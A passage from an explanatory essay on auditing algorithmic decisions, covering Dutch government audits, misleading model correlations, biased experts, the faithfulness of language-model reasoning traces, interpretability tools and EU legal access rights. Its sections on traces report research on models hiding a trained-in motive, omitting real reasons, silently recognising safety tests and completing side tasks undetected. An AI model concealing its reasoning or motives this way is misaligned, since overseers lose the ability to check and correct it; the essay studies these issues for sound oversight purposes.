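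The three algorithms that passed match traffic fines to addresses, flag welfare payments for checking and help decide who is medically fit to drive. Of the six that failed, three did so mainly because the organisations could not show that only the right staff could access the data or change the algorithm. The other three had several faults each. The police, for example, forecast crime from historical data without checking for bias, although heavier policing of some districts in the past could have distorted those data.

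The National Office for Identity Data was in the worst position. It used an outside supplier's software to judge the quality of passport photographs, under a contract with no clear terms about the algorithm. The office did not know which variables the software used and couldn't check whether it still worked as intended. If the software had rejected photographs of people of certain nationalities more often, nobody there could have explained why. Even an assessor with unlimited access to the office, its files and its staff would have needed the supplier to answer these questions.

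The auditors seldom found the algorithms opaque. The organisations generally let them inspect the models, and the auditors could explain in outline how these worked. But the organisations often knew too little about their own systems. Most had not checked for bias, and staff often took the absence of error messages as a guarantee that everything was working. The agency that paid Covid support to businesses used its experience to improve later versions of its risk model, but it had not analysed the differences between what businesses applied for and what it granted. The Court therefore could not tell whether the agency was right to approve or reject those applications.

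Interviews at that agency and its ministry also established who made the decisions. The risk model could approve an application but not reject one. It passed doubtful cases to an official, with a note on what to look at, such as missing or contradictory information. The reason in a rejection letter therefore came from an official, perhaps prompted by the note. An assessor who examined only the model would have missed the official's part in the decision.

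The Court chose the nine algorithms partly because it expected problems, so six failures out of nine is not an estimate for the whole government. It assessed controls, using documents, conversations and what the auditors observed during those conversations. It noted that the bodies whose algorithms made decisions explained those decisions to applicants, for example by letter, but testing whether the explanations were true would have required running cases through the algorithms.

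Some of the audited bodies disputed the findings. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) calls the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying". The responsible minister of state asked the departments' own information and privacy officers whether the six algorithms could stay in use, and their answers satisfied her for the time being. She was again relying on insiders, but these officers had a duty to look for problems.

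Two years later the Court counted 433 AI systems that the Dutch government was using or had tested. About half had no proper risk assessment and only 5% were in the official register, according to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). For many of these systems, an assessor would have little documentation to compare with what the staff said.

### True of the data, dangerous as advice

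Developers can explain how a rule got into a model, but it may take someone else to see that the rule is dangerous. The standard example is a model that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015, which predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to do badly. It had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

The methods covered so far would have confirmed this. An assessor who added asthma to a patient's record would have seen the predicted risk fall. The training data showed the same pattern, with asthma patients dying less often. The explanation "asthma lowered this patient's score" would have been faithful.

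A doctor would object at once, because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The doctor could also explain the records. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and come to hospital sooner, and hospital staff regard them as high-risk and treat them faster and more intensively. Some invented figures show how this misleads a model:

| Patient | Risk of death with ordinary care | Risk with intensive care | Care they usually got | Risk in the records |
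|---|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 20% | 5% | Intensive | 5% |
| Without asthma | 10% | 4% | Ordinary | 10% |

The model learns from the last column that asthma halves the risk. If a hospital then used the score to decide who needed less care, it would choose the asthma patients first and raise their risk from 5% to 20%. In symbols, the model has estimated

Pr(death | asthma, the care such patients usually received)

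but the hospital needs

Pr(death | asthma, ordinary care).

The records contain hardly any cases of the second kind because doctors prevented most of them. More records from the same hospital would only increase the model's confidence in the wrong number. The records don't show how doctors chose treatments, and the simplest way to find out is to ask a doctor.

Lenders can make the same mistake. Suppose loan officers always required self-employed applicants to find a guarantor, a person who promises to pay if the borrower doesn't. Those borrowers repaid well, and the model learned that self-employment predicts repayment. If the lender drops the guarantors because the model now makes the decisions, its losses will rise. An experienced officer could have predicted this if shown what the model had learned about self-employment in general, which a single refusal letter would not have revealed.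 Caruana and colleagues similarly concluded that models should be simple enough for experts to inspect the relationships in them.

### Experts who agree too easily

Asthma was an easy case because it affects breathing and every doctor has a firm view about it. If the model had linked skin cancer to survival instead, a doctor might not have known whether the link was an error or a discovery. People use machine learning partly to find patterns that nobody expected, so an expert's surprise is a reason to investigate a rule before deciding whether to reject it.

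Experts can also be too ready to approve a finding. An analysis of employment records found that workers who had installed their own web browser stayed in their jobs longer. An executive at the company involved suggested that people who install one are informed consumers. That may be right, but if these workers had left sooner, it would have been just as easy to explain the result by calling them restless.

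An expert who finds an explanation sensible has judged only how plausible it is. Suppose a loan officer accepts 90% of faithful explanations but also 80% of unfaithful ones. If the assessor initially gives an explanation a 50% chance of being faithful, the officer's approval raises that probability only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. A rejection is more informative, lowering it to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2), or about 33%.

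The assessor can measure these rates with a blind test. The officer sees some past refusals with reasons that paired queries have confirmed, and others with reasons that the queries have contradicted. An officer who approves both kinds of reason equally often cannot help the assessor judge faithfulness, but may still know a great deal about guarantors. The dog-breed study by Adebayo and colleagues was a related test, but it did not measure how well specialists judge explanations in their own field.

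The assessor can also ask the officer to write down which factors ought to matter, and in which direction, before seeing the explanation. This makes it harder for the officer to invent a justification afterwards. The assessor might also consult someone with different loyalties, such as an adviser to people whom banks have refused.

### Staff with something to lose

The developers who know most about a system also have the most to lose if it turns out to be faulty. A company can decide which developers an auditor meets, and an auditor who depends on the company for future work may not object. Casper and colleagues warn that companies tend to prefer auditors who reach favourable conclusions, including conclusions based on incomplete information from the company.

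Assessors of language models often need the developers' practical help as well as their answers. Casper and colleagues list computing power, help with fine-tuning, realistic test cases and ways of connecting a model to outside tools. Without such help, an assessor may conclude that a model can't do something when it only needed better instructions. Casper and colleagues hope that developers will answer specific requests in good faith, but leave open how a law could require this. A sensible division is for the assessor to decide what to test and what the results mean, and for the developers to help run the test properly.

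Providers may prefer to answer in writing. A written answer commits the company to a statement that an assessor can later compare with the code, but careful wording can hide relevant facts. "The model does not receive the postcode" is true even if the model receives a "regional index" calculated from the postcode. It is better to ask which inputs depend in any way on the applicant's address, who checked this, and how. Without a follow-up conversation, the assessor may never learn that the person who wrote the answer had only asked a colleague.

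Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies, which differ partly in how much auditors rely on the company's own statements. Auditors rely on them heavily at the lower levels and can rule out significant deception only at the highest. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing practice at the first level and considered the top two not yet feasible, so even a good audit at that time accepted some of the company's answers without verifying them.

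Employees may also be afraid to answer honestly. Suppose the lender dismisses a developer a month after she talked to the assessor. The lender says she broke its rules on confidential files, but she says it is punishing her for speaking openly.

Outsiders cannot tell from these statements whether she broke a reasonable rule. Her colleagues can't easily tell either, so the cautious choice when answering the assessor's questions is to say less. If the assessor later hears of no concerns, the team might have none or might be keeping them to itself.

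The provider can reduce the problem by stating in writing, before the first interview, which subjects staff may discuss and which files they may show, and by promising not to punish anyone who keeps to those limits. The assessor can ask to speak to staff without managers present, and can leave names out of the notes. Leaving out names doesn't protect people in a small team, though. If only one developer warned the lender about the postcode, management will know who talked, so the assessor should look for the email in which the developer gave the warning and cite that instead of the interview.

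## Checking a language model's account of its own reasoning

Suppose the lender replaces its scoring model with a language model. The file on a refused applicant then contains a reasoning trace that mentions the monthly instalment and the applicant's income but not the postcode. How far an auditor can rely on that omission as evidence that the model ignored the postcode depends on how the developers trained it.

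### How training can shape a trace

Developers use reinforcement learning (RL) to teach language models to reason. In each attempt at a task, called an episode, the model produces text, a program called a grader or reward function scores it, and the training algorithm changes the model's weights to make high-scoring text more likely. The grader may be a few lines of code that compare the answer with the correct one, or another language model that reads and scores the attempt. Anthropic and OpenAI intend to keep the model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought (CoT), hidden from the grader.

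Suppose the lender's grader does see the trace and takes off marks whenever the trace mentions the applicant's neighbourhood. Training could then produce a model that no longer relies on the neighbourhood, or one that still relies on it but doesn't mention it. In either case, the trace would discuss income and instalments.

In an invented example, an assessor initially gives a 50% chance that the model relies on the postcode. If an ungraded model that relied on the postcode would mention it in 80% of traces, a trace that doesn't mention it lowers that chance to about 17%. If grading had cut the mentions to 5% of traces, the same trace would lower it only to 49%. The trace is identical in both cases, so the assessor has to know what the grader saw.

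### Whether the trace produced the answer

Hiding the trace from the grader removes this pressure, but it doesn't guarantee that the trace is faithful. One way to test whether a trace affects the answer is to change the trace. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three openly available models for lists in which each model nearly always includes a particular item, such as Albert Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted into the trace a reason for leaving him out, worded as if the model had written it. Some reasons were plausible, such as the misuse of his name by pseudoscientific groups, while others were extreme statements of hatred for humans.

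They collected 100 answers to each of 50 questions from each of three models under each of three conditions (no insertion, a plausible reason, an extreme reason), for a total of 45,000 answers. Without an insertion, every model named the expected item more than 99% of the time. After each answer with an insertion, they asked the model why it had left the item out, and a second language model judged whether the reply gave the inserted reason.

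| Model | Still named the item: plausible reason | Still named the item: extreme reason | Reply gave the inserted reason: plausible | Reply gave the inserted reason: extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.6% | 26.4% | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.1% | 8.1% | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.9% | 7.8% | 14.2% | 1.0% |

The insertions clearly changed the answers. The replies mostly offered other, more presentable reasons, such as a wish to cover a range of fields.

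The figures for DeepSeek-R1 make it look worse than it was, because Hao and colleagues report follow-up questions for all 30,000 answers with an insertion, and DeepSeek-R1 often had no omission to explain. Counting only the omissions could raise its rate to as much as 63% for plausible reasons, but only to 7% for extreme ones. All three models gave the plausible reasons far more often than the extreme ones. We would expect this if their developers had rewarded agreeable answers, but the experiment did not test this cause.

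An assessor should treat a reasoning trace written before the decision as different evidence from a reason requested afterwards. If the lender produces its refusal letters by asking the model why it refused, a letter may omit a reason that is in the trace.

An inserted sentence can change an answer, but that leaves open how much models depend on the traces they write themselves. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured this before and after training with a grader that looked only at the final answer. They cut a trace off after *k* tokens and made the model answer at once. They then compared the probability of its original answer at that point, *p*ₖ, with the probability after the full trace of *T* tokens, *p*_T. The average over all cut-off points is a score they call the causal importance of reasoning:

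CIR = (1/*T*) · Σₖ JS(*p*ₖ, *p*_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which here measures how far apart two probabilities are and is zero when they are equal. Suppose the lender's model would refuse an applicant with probability 0.98 after the full trace, and with probability 0.97 wherever the assessor cut the trace off. The score would be close to zero, and the sentences about the instalment would have contributed almost nothing to the refusal. Yu and colleagues also measured sufficiency, which is whether a second model gives the same answer when it sees only the trace as when it sees both the trace and the question.

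One study trained small models on 40 puzzle-like tasks. In the main experiment, on a model with 3 billion weights, the causal importance of the reasoning traces fell on 19 tasks and their sufficiency fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where training had raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where both scores ended low, a model trained to answer without any reasoning did about as well, so the traces were probably unnecessary.

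Commercial models are much larger, and on hard problems their reasoning improves their answers. But a large model may well be able to judge a loan application without writing out any reasoning, so its trace could matter as little as those in the puzzles. An assessor can measure how much the trace matters only with permission to cut it short and see the resulting probabilities.

Yu and colleagues raised both scores by training on a small set of good traces beforehand, and also by adding the scores to the reward, without loss of accuracy. But rewarding sufficiency means rewarding traces that another model judges complete, so an assessor would need to know whether the developers had done this.

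A trace can also help a model reach the right answer without being a valid argument for it. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained very small models on artificial school mathematics problems for which a program can check every step. On problems like those in training, correct answers nearly always came with valid traces. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of correct answers came with invalid traces. More than half of these invalid traces had no errors of form or arithmetic but used the wrong quantity, as if the lender's model had compared the instalment with the household's income instead of the applicant's.

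Some of these cases were probably luck, because a program that always answered zero would be right about 15% of the time. But luck can't explain the results of a model that the researchers trained on traces with some of the text shuffled. With the lightest shuffling, none of the model's traces passed the check, yet it solved 60.1% of the hardest problems, compared with 58.0% for the model trained on clean traces.

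Puduppully and colleagues did not measure whether the traces were faithful, and they point out that a model may still do useful reasoning internally when its written trace is invalid. But their results mean that an assessor can't conclude from a correct loan decision that the written reasoning is sound, especially when the application is unlike those in the model's training data.

### Graders that saw the traces

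In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that they had mistakenly exposed traces to graders. In its April risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed the traces to reward code in about 8% of RL episodes. The error affected tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of STEM problems. In some cases, the traces reached preference models, which score text by how much people would like it. Two other Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, went through training with the same fault.

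In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026), Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, lists two earlier incidents. In one, a separate error exposed fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's reasoning traces, mostly near the end of training. In the other, which involved Claude Opus 4, Anthropic seems to have been unclear about whether it wanted to keep traces away from graders at all.

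The larger error went unnoticed for a long time. Redwood Research speculated that this was because many groups had been building training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It estimated that finding the error should have taken a few hours' work. Someone could have read exactly what the grader received in 100 random episodes. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that a sample of 100 includes none of them is about 1 in 4,000 (0.92¹⁰⁰). The same check would have missed the smaller error at least 99% of the time.

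Redwood Research also proposed altering the trace, leaving the rest of the episode unchanged, and seeing whether the score changes. A computer could run this check on any number of episodes. It applies the paired query from the loan form to the grader.

Anthropic says it does not know whether the exposure significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but it reports some relevant tests. When researchers replaced the model's traces with paraphrases, it solved mathematics problems just as well, so it was not relying on a hidden code in the wording. Another test measured how often a model could complete a side task without revealing it. In cases with long traces, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview, which suggests slightly more control over what the trace contains. Neither test isolates the effect of the error, because that would require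 a copy of the model trained without the error. Opus 4.6, one of the models used for comparison, had been trained with the same error.

Anthropic has "little confidence" that any leading model's trace gives a complete and accurate picture of its reasoning. It makes the weaker claim that a model is probably not doing complex step-by-step reasoning about a subject that never appears in its trace, because it would need the trace as working space. This might reassure an assessor who suspected that the lender's model was calculating each applicant's lifetime profitability without showing it. It doesn't help an assessor rule out a penalty for the applicant's postcode, because a network could apply a simple one without writing down any steps.

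*A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026), by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, assesses OpenAI's own account and describes how the company searched for and found its error. OpenAI built a system that automatically detects training on reasoning traces and ran it on past training runs. It found that language models acting as graders had received reasoning traces during part of the training of several released models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of episodes.

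OpenAI then looked for damage by comparing the scores of graders that could see the trace with those of graders that could not, and found no clear difference. It also tracked a monitorability score, which measures how much a reader can learn about a model's behaviour from its traces. The score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, it deliberately graded traces to see how much grading it took to change them. All but one of these experiments used more graded samples than the error had affected in any released model, and the properties OpenAI measured did not change substantially.

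Shlegeris mostly agrees with OpenAI that the effect was probably small. He writes that the investigation removed 80% of the concern that news of the error would otherwise have added. He thinks the evidence rules out a large, easily measured effect but not one confined to rare cases. Suppose the model's trace mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader lowers the score only in those episodes. Training could then remove the mentions and leave the goal. Only about 15 in every million episodes would be of this kind (the review gives 150, apparently by mistake), so the overall measurements would hardly change. Shlegeris puts the chance that the grading suppressed something like this at about 3%.

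Ruling this out requires knowing how much weak pressure of this kind it takes to change a trace, and how much the models received. OpenAI knows how much reinforcement learning it used, but keeps the figure secret for commercial reasons. Shlegeris thinks the amount may be so large that even a tiny fraction of it exceeds the training in almost all published research on the question. Readers' confidence in the evidence therefore depends partly on what they assume about the withheld figure.

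No outsider could have discovered either error from the models' outputs. What a grader received is recorded in the training code and its records, and the outputs looked normal even to OpenAI's researchers, who knew which stages of training to examine. In its post about Anthropic, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its traces free of such pressure, and noted how openly OpenAI's models described intended misbehaviour in them. It learned of OpenAI's error only when OpenAI shared a draft of its findings. The weights would not have revealed the error either, because they contain no record of what the grader read.

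A model can also pick up habits from earlier models. Early in Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic used transcripts from earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Some of those models had incentives to keep harmful content out of their traces. Rewarding a model's final answers can also change what it writes in its traces. Shlegeris thinks it very plausible that both effects matter more than the small amount of accidental grading of traces. An assessor who wants to rely on a trace should therefore ask whether any grader saw the traces, which models supplied the training text, and what the graders rewarded in the answers.

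### Models with planted motives

A model's explanations are easiest to check when researchers already know something that influences its decisions. They can arrange this by training a particular preference into the model. For example, they could fine-tune a copy of the lender's model to penalise applicants from certain postcodes, then ask it which factors it considers. If the reply mentioned only income, the assessor would have reason to distrust the original model's account of how it uses postcodes.

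In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a motive planted in a model. One team trained the model to favour whatever it had learned reward models score highly, even when this didn't help the user. The model picked up 52 odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Four other teams, who didn't know about the motive, investigated the model freely for a while, then received one of the habits and had to explain its underlying cause. The three teams that worked with the model and a representative sample of its training data found the motive, but the fourth, which could only send queries, did not.

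The developers had trained this model to hide its motive, so asking it directly was unlikely to work. Researchers have since tried to make direct questions more useful. *Introspection Adapters*, published on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* in April 2026, introduces a way to train a language model to report behaviours it learned during fine-tuning. Researchers who chose those behaviours can mark each report as right or wrong.

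Methods that succeed on planted behaviours may not work on ones that nobody intended. A planted motive usually comes from a distinct set of training documents, while a penalty for living in a certain postcode might come from thousands of loan records, none of them suspicious on its own.

### Turning internal activity into text

Other methods read a model's activations, so they do not depend on what the model writes about itself. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, score Anthropic's natural language autoencoders on how well the second copy of the model rebuilds the activations from the first copy's description:

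1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (variance of the original activations)

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means it is perfect. The autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions failed to convey 20% to 40% of the variation. The descriptions also don't have to be true to score well, because a false statement raises the score if it helps the second copy rebuild the activations.

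The researchers therefore checked some descriptions by experiment. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a couplet's first line, ending in "grab it". Before the model wrote the second line, the description of its activations already mentioned a rabbit, and the model ended the couplet with that word. The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's own activations. When the added difference was strong enough, the rhyme changed about half the time, so the description had reflected something that influenced the output.

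An assessor could test the lender's model in the same way. A description that mentions a poor neighbourhood suggests that the model represented the neighbourhood, but not that this caused the refusal. To test that, the assessor would have to edit out the neighbourhood and see whether the decision changed.

Anthropic also tried the method on a model with the planted motive from its 2025 exercise. It reports that an automated auditor that could read the descriptions found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% with other tools.

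Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false descriptions tend to get the theme right but the details wrong. For a text about a historical dynasty, for instance, a description might name a king the text never mentions. Claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. An assessor can check a claim about the loan application by reading the application, but a claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to verify.

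The descriptions also suggest that traces leave things out. In one safety test, which gave Claude opportunities to take destructive actions while programming, the descriptions showed signs in 16% of cases that Claude had recognised the test, although it never wrote this down. The figure for ordinary conversations was below 1%. Such recognition is also a problem for paired queries, which assume that the system treats an assessor's forms like anyone else's.

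Newer models make such methods more important. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's traces harder to monitor than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. These findings weaken Anthropic's claim that complex reasoning would show up in the trace, since a model that needs to write out less of its reasoning can do more that doesn't appear there.

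Lindsey's team at Anthropic has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and concentrates on work likely to help safety within about 18 months. Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. In related work, *LatentQA* trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about activations, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a more reliable way to identify the concepts represented in a model's middle layers.

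Outsiders can use natural language autoencoders on several open models because Anthropic has released trained versions for them. For a closed model, they need the company to provide the activations or run the method for them. Even then, they may need the training data to find out where a behaviour came from. For example, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a non-native speaker of English, which led Anthropic's researchers to search the training data. They found prompts translated into English and paired with replies still in the original language.

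## When the law gives an assessor access

If the lender refuses to show the assessor anything, whether anyone can overrule it depends on who is asking. A financial supervisor can demand loan records that the applicant who was denied the loan will never see. A murder defendant in New Jersey won an order for source code that its maker had offered only on terms his lawyers rejected. A group of journalists obtained an entire fraud model from a city that had stopped using it.

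### Regulators

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These include software used to assess whether people are creditworthy or qualify for public benefits. National market surveillance authorities enforce the requirements. For a bank's credit-scoring model, that authority is normally the country's financial supervisor.

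According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 74*, an online copy of the provision, these authorities get full access to the provider's documentation and to its training, validation and testing data, as far as their tasks require it. Source code is harder to get. The authority has to give reasons for its request and meet two conditions:

- It needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.
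- It has exhausted the tests and checks that the provider's data and documents allow, or they have proved insufficient.

The lender whose programmer deducted 40 points for certain districts shows how this could work. The supervisor would start with the loan records and find that borrowers in those districts repaid as well as others. It would then run paired queries and find that the lender refuses applicants from those districts anyway. If nothing in the documents explains the difference, the checks have proved insufficient, and the supervisor can ask for the code.

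This order saves effort when the easier checks raise a suspicion, but those checks don't reveal some faults. New Jersey's breath tester passed its tests with known solutions, and a regulator bound by Article 74 would have struggled to argue that it needed the code of a device that kept passing. An authority that has run every available test may ask for the code even if nothing failed, but it must still show that it needs the code.

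The requirements that the first condition refers to cover matters such as risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy, but none of them requires a refusal letter to be true. A supervisor who wants to check a letter against the code would have to tie the request to one of the listed duties, for instance by arguing that a log is an inadequate record if it omits the 40-point deduction. That argument seems reasonable, but no court can have tested it, because the duties don't apply yet.

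The European Commission's *Annex VII*, another part of the Act, sets out the powers of notified bodies, the testing organisations that certify some high-risk systems before sale. They get the data sets on terms similar to Article 74's, can run their own tests if the provider's don't satisfy them, and may visit the premises where the provider develops the system. Once they have exhausted all other reasonable means, they can also examine the trained model and its parameters, including the weights, but they have no express right to the source code. An authority does have a right to the code under Article 74, which doesn't mention weights. Only the authority's powers matter in the lender's case, because the Act lets providers of credit-scoring systems assess their own compliance.

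An older EU regulation on product checks makes up for some of this. It allows authorities to acquire samples under a cover identity and take them apart, and Article 74 lets them do so remotely. A supervisor could send the lender invented applications that look like those of real customers, which would remove one of the main weaknesses of query-based audits.

An equality body that suspects the postcode is standing in for ethnicity has less direct access to the lender's documents. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law dated 8 July 2026 on EUR-Lex (the EU's legal database), rewrote Article 77, which covers bodies that protect fundamental rights. These bodies now ask the market surveillance authority for the documents, and the authority must get them from the lender if necessary. If the documents don't settle the matter, the equality body can ask the authority to organise a technical test.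 The article gives the equality body no right to the source code, though other laws may.

### What applies in December 2026

Most of the Act, including these powers, became applicable on 2 August 2026, but the omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the duties that go with them. These start on 2 December 2027 for credit scoring, welfare and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In December 2026, a supervisor therefore has the power to request source code to check requirements that do not yet apply.

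If the lender puts its model into service before December 2027, the Act will apply to it only once the lender significantly changes the design. Many lenders retrain their models regularly, and the provision doesn't specify whether retraining on new loans counts as a change of design. If retraining doesn't count, a model could stay outside the Act for many years. Public authorities must make their systems comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

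Enforcement also requires authorities to carry it out. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written as the omnibus took effect, reports that only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had definitively notified the Commission of their contact points. Notifications from Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain were awaiting final domestic decisions.

Providers of general-purpose models, the large models on which others build products, already have duties, which began in August 2025. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can enforce these duties against providers of the most advanced models.

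### The Commission's powers over large models and platforms

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance when the company's documents are not enough. It can demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the separate power to demand information as the foundation of enforcement, because the Office can't judge compliance without reliable facts about what a model can do and how the company trained it.

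The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to ask, in such an evaluation, for access to the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, and for the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission's access may include every level of access that the company's own employees have. These rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

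In principle, this access is enough to test a language model's account of its reasoning. An evaluator who can change the model's state could cut reasoning traces short or edit activations, and one with employee-level access might be able to get the records of what the graders saw. The Commission can also require the company to switch off logging of the evaluation, so that it can't study the questions and prepare for the next round.

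The Commission may send independent experts. It must consider their ties to AI companies, including any contracts from at least the previous 12 months, but such a contract does not automatically disqualify them. A stricter rule would exclude many of the most experienced people, because AI companies are major customers for this kind of work.

The omnibus also put the AI Office in charge of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI in very large online platforms. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the Office's inspectors may enter the premises, copy records, question staff and record the answers. A company that gives incorrect or incomplete answers risks penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to correct them. This provision deals with evasive developers more directly than any other in the Act. It wouldn't help with the lender,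 even if the lender switched to a language model, because financial institutions remain under their own supervisors.

The Digital Services Act of 2022 gives the Commission comparable powers over platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It can order them to give it access to their databases and algorithms and to explain how their recommendation systems work. X left the weights out of the code it published, but the Commission can demand unpublished material. In January 2025 it asked X for internal documents on its recommendation system and recent changes to it. Cen and Alur note that the law also requires yearly independent audits, and that no auditor may serve the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

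Researchers have their own right of access under this law, once a national regulator has vetted them. They must be independent of commercial interests, able to keep the data safe, and studying systemic risks, such as threats to elections or public health. The platform then has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data or that disclosure would endanger its security or trade secrets, and if it objects it must propose an alternative. The detailed procedure took effect on 29 October 2025. Platforms must separately let researchers use data that is already public, and in December 2025 the Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly for obstructing this. A researcher could use the vetted route to study which kinds of post X promotes, but it is poorly suited to finding out why X hid one user's post.

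### People affected by a decision

A refused loan applicant can't demand the code, the loan records or the model's weights. Two European statutes give them a right to an explanation instead.

Under the older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to a purely automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2022, Bordt and colleagues found it legally uncertain how to interpret such duties and whether EU law treated explanations as an end in themselves or as one means to transparency.

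The Court of Justice of the European Union removed much of this uncertainty in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she could require an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her personal data to reach the result. Neither a copy of the formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because an ordinary person could not follow either.

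An explanation of the principles actually applied is in effect a faithful explanation. But the court added that it might be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their data had been different. That is a counterfactual explanation, which can be true and still hide the effect of the postcode.

Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret. The court ruled that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. The ruling also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. This part of the judgment may matter more for checking explanations than the right itself, because an authority that holds the material can compare the lender's letter with it, provided its staff can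 read the material.

The second right is in the AI Act. Bordt and colleagues found no general duty to explain in the 2022 draft, but the final version contains one for high-risk systems. Under Article 86, anyone significantly affected by a decision made with such a system can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision from the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Unlike the GDPR right, this one also covers decisions in which a human takes part. If a loan officer refuses an applicant after looking at a score, the applicant can ask how the score contributed to the decision.

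BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the umbrella group of European consumer organisations, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc expects the article to have limited practical effect, because it covers only high-risk systems and overlaps with the GDPR, which takes precedence where both apply. Article 86 has applied since August 2026, but the rules that define high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, so an applicant who relied on it before then would probably fail.

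Neither statute gives applicants a way to check the lender's answer. Applicants receive a second statement from the lender, perhaps more detailed than the first, and can complain to an authority if they don't believe it.

### Parties to a lawsuit

Two American criminal cases about secret software ended differently. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin judge had seen Eric Loomis's COMPAS risk score before sentencing him to six years in prison. Northpointe, the developer, would not disclose how it calculated the scores. Loomis asked to be resentenced, arguing that the secrecy violated his right to be sentenced based on accurate information.

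The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected the argument. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers on his questionnaire and the public records behind the score, and that the judge had not relied on the score alone. But it required future reports to carry a warning to judges about the tool's limits, including that the developer kept its method secret.

The court tested only whether the inputs were right, which isn't enough to establish accuracy. A defendant can confirm his age and previous arrests without learning whether the formula combines them sensibly or the program implements it correctly. A judge who reads the warning learns that nobody in the courtroom knows this, but not what to do about it.

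In *State v. Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey murder case, the prosecution relied on the DNA program TrueAllele. Corey Pickett's lawyers wanted the source code before a hearing on whether the program was reliable enough to use at trial. Cybergenetics offered an inspection on conditions that included handwritten notes only and a liability of one million dollars if the code leaked. The appeals court ordered disclosure under a protective order, a court order that limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. The court considered four factors:

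- whether there was a rational basis for the request, including support from experts
- how specific the request was
- how the court could protect the company's intellectual property
- any other circumstances particular to the case

Pickett's experts had explained what they would look for, and the court knew that reviews of other DNA programs had exposed faults. It concluded that, without examining the code, nobody could realistically find that the program implemented its science properly.

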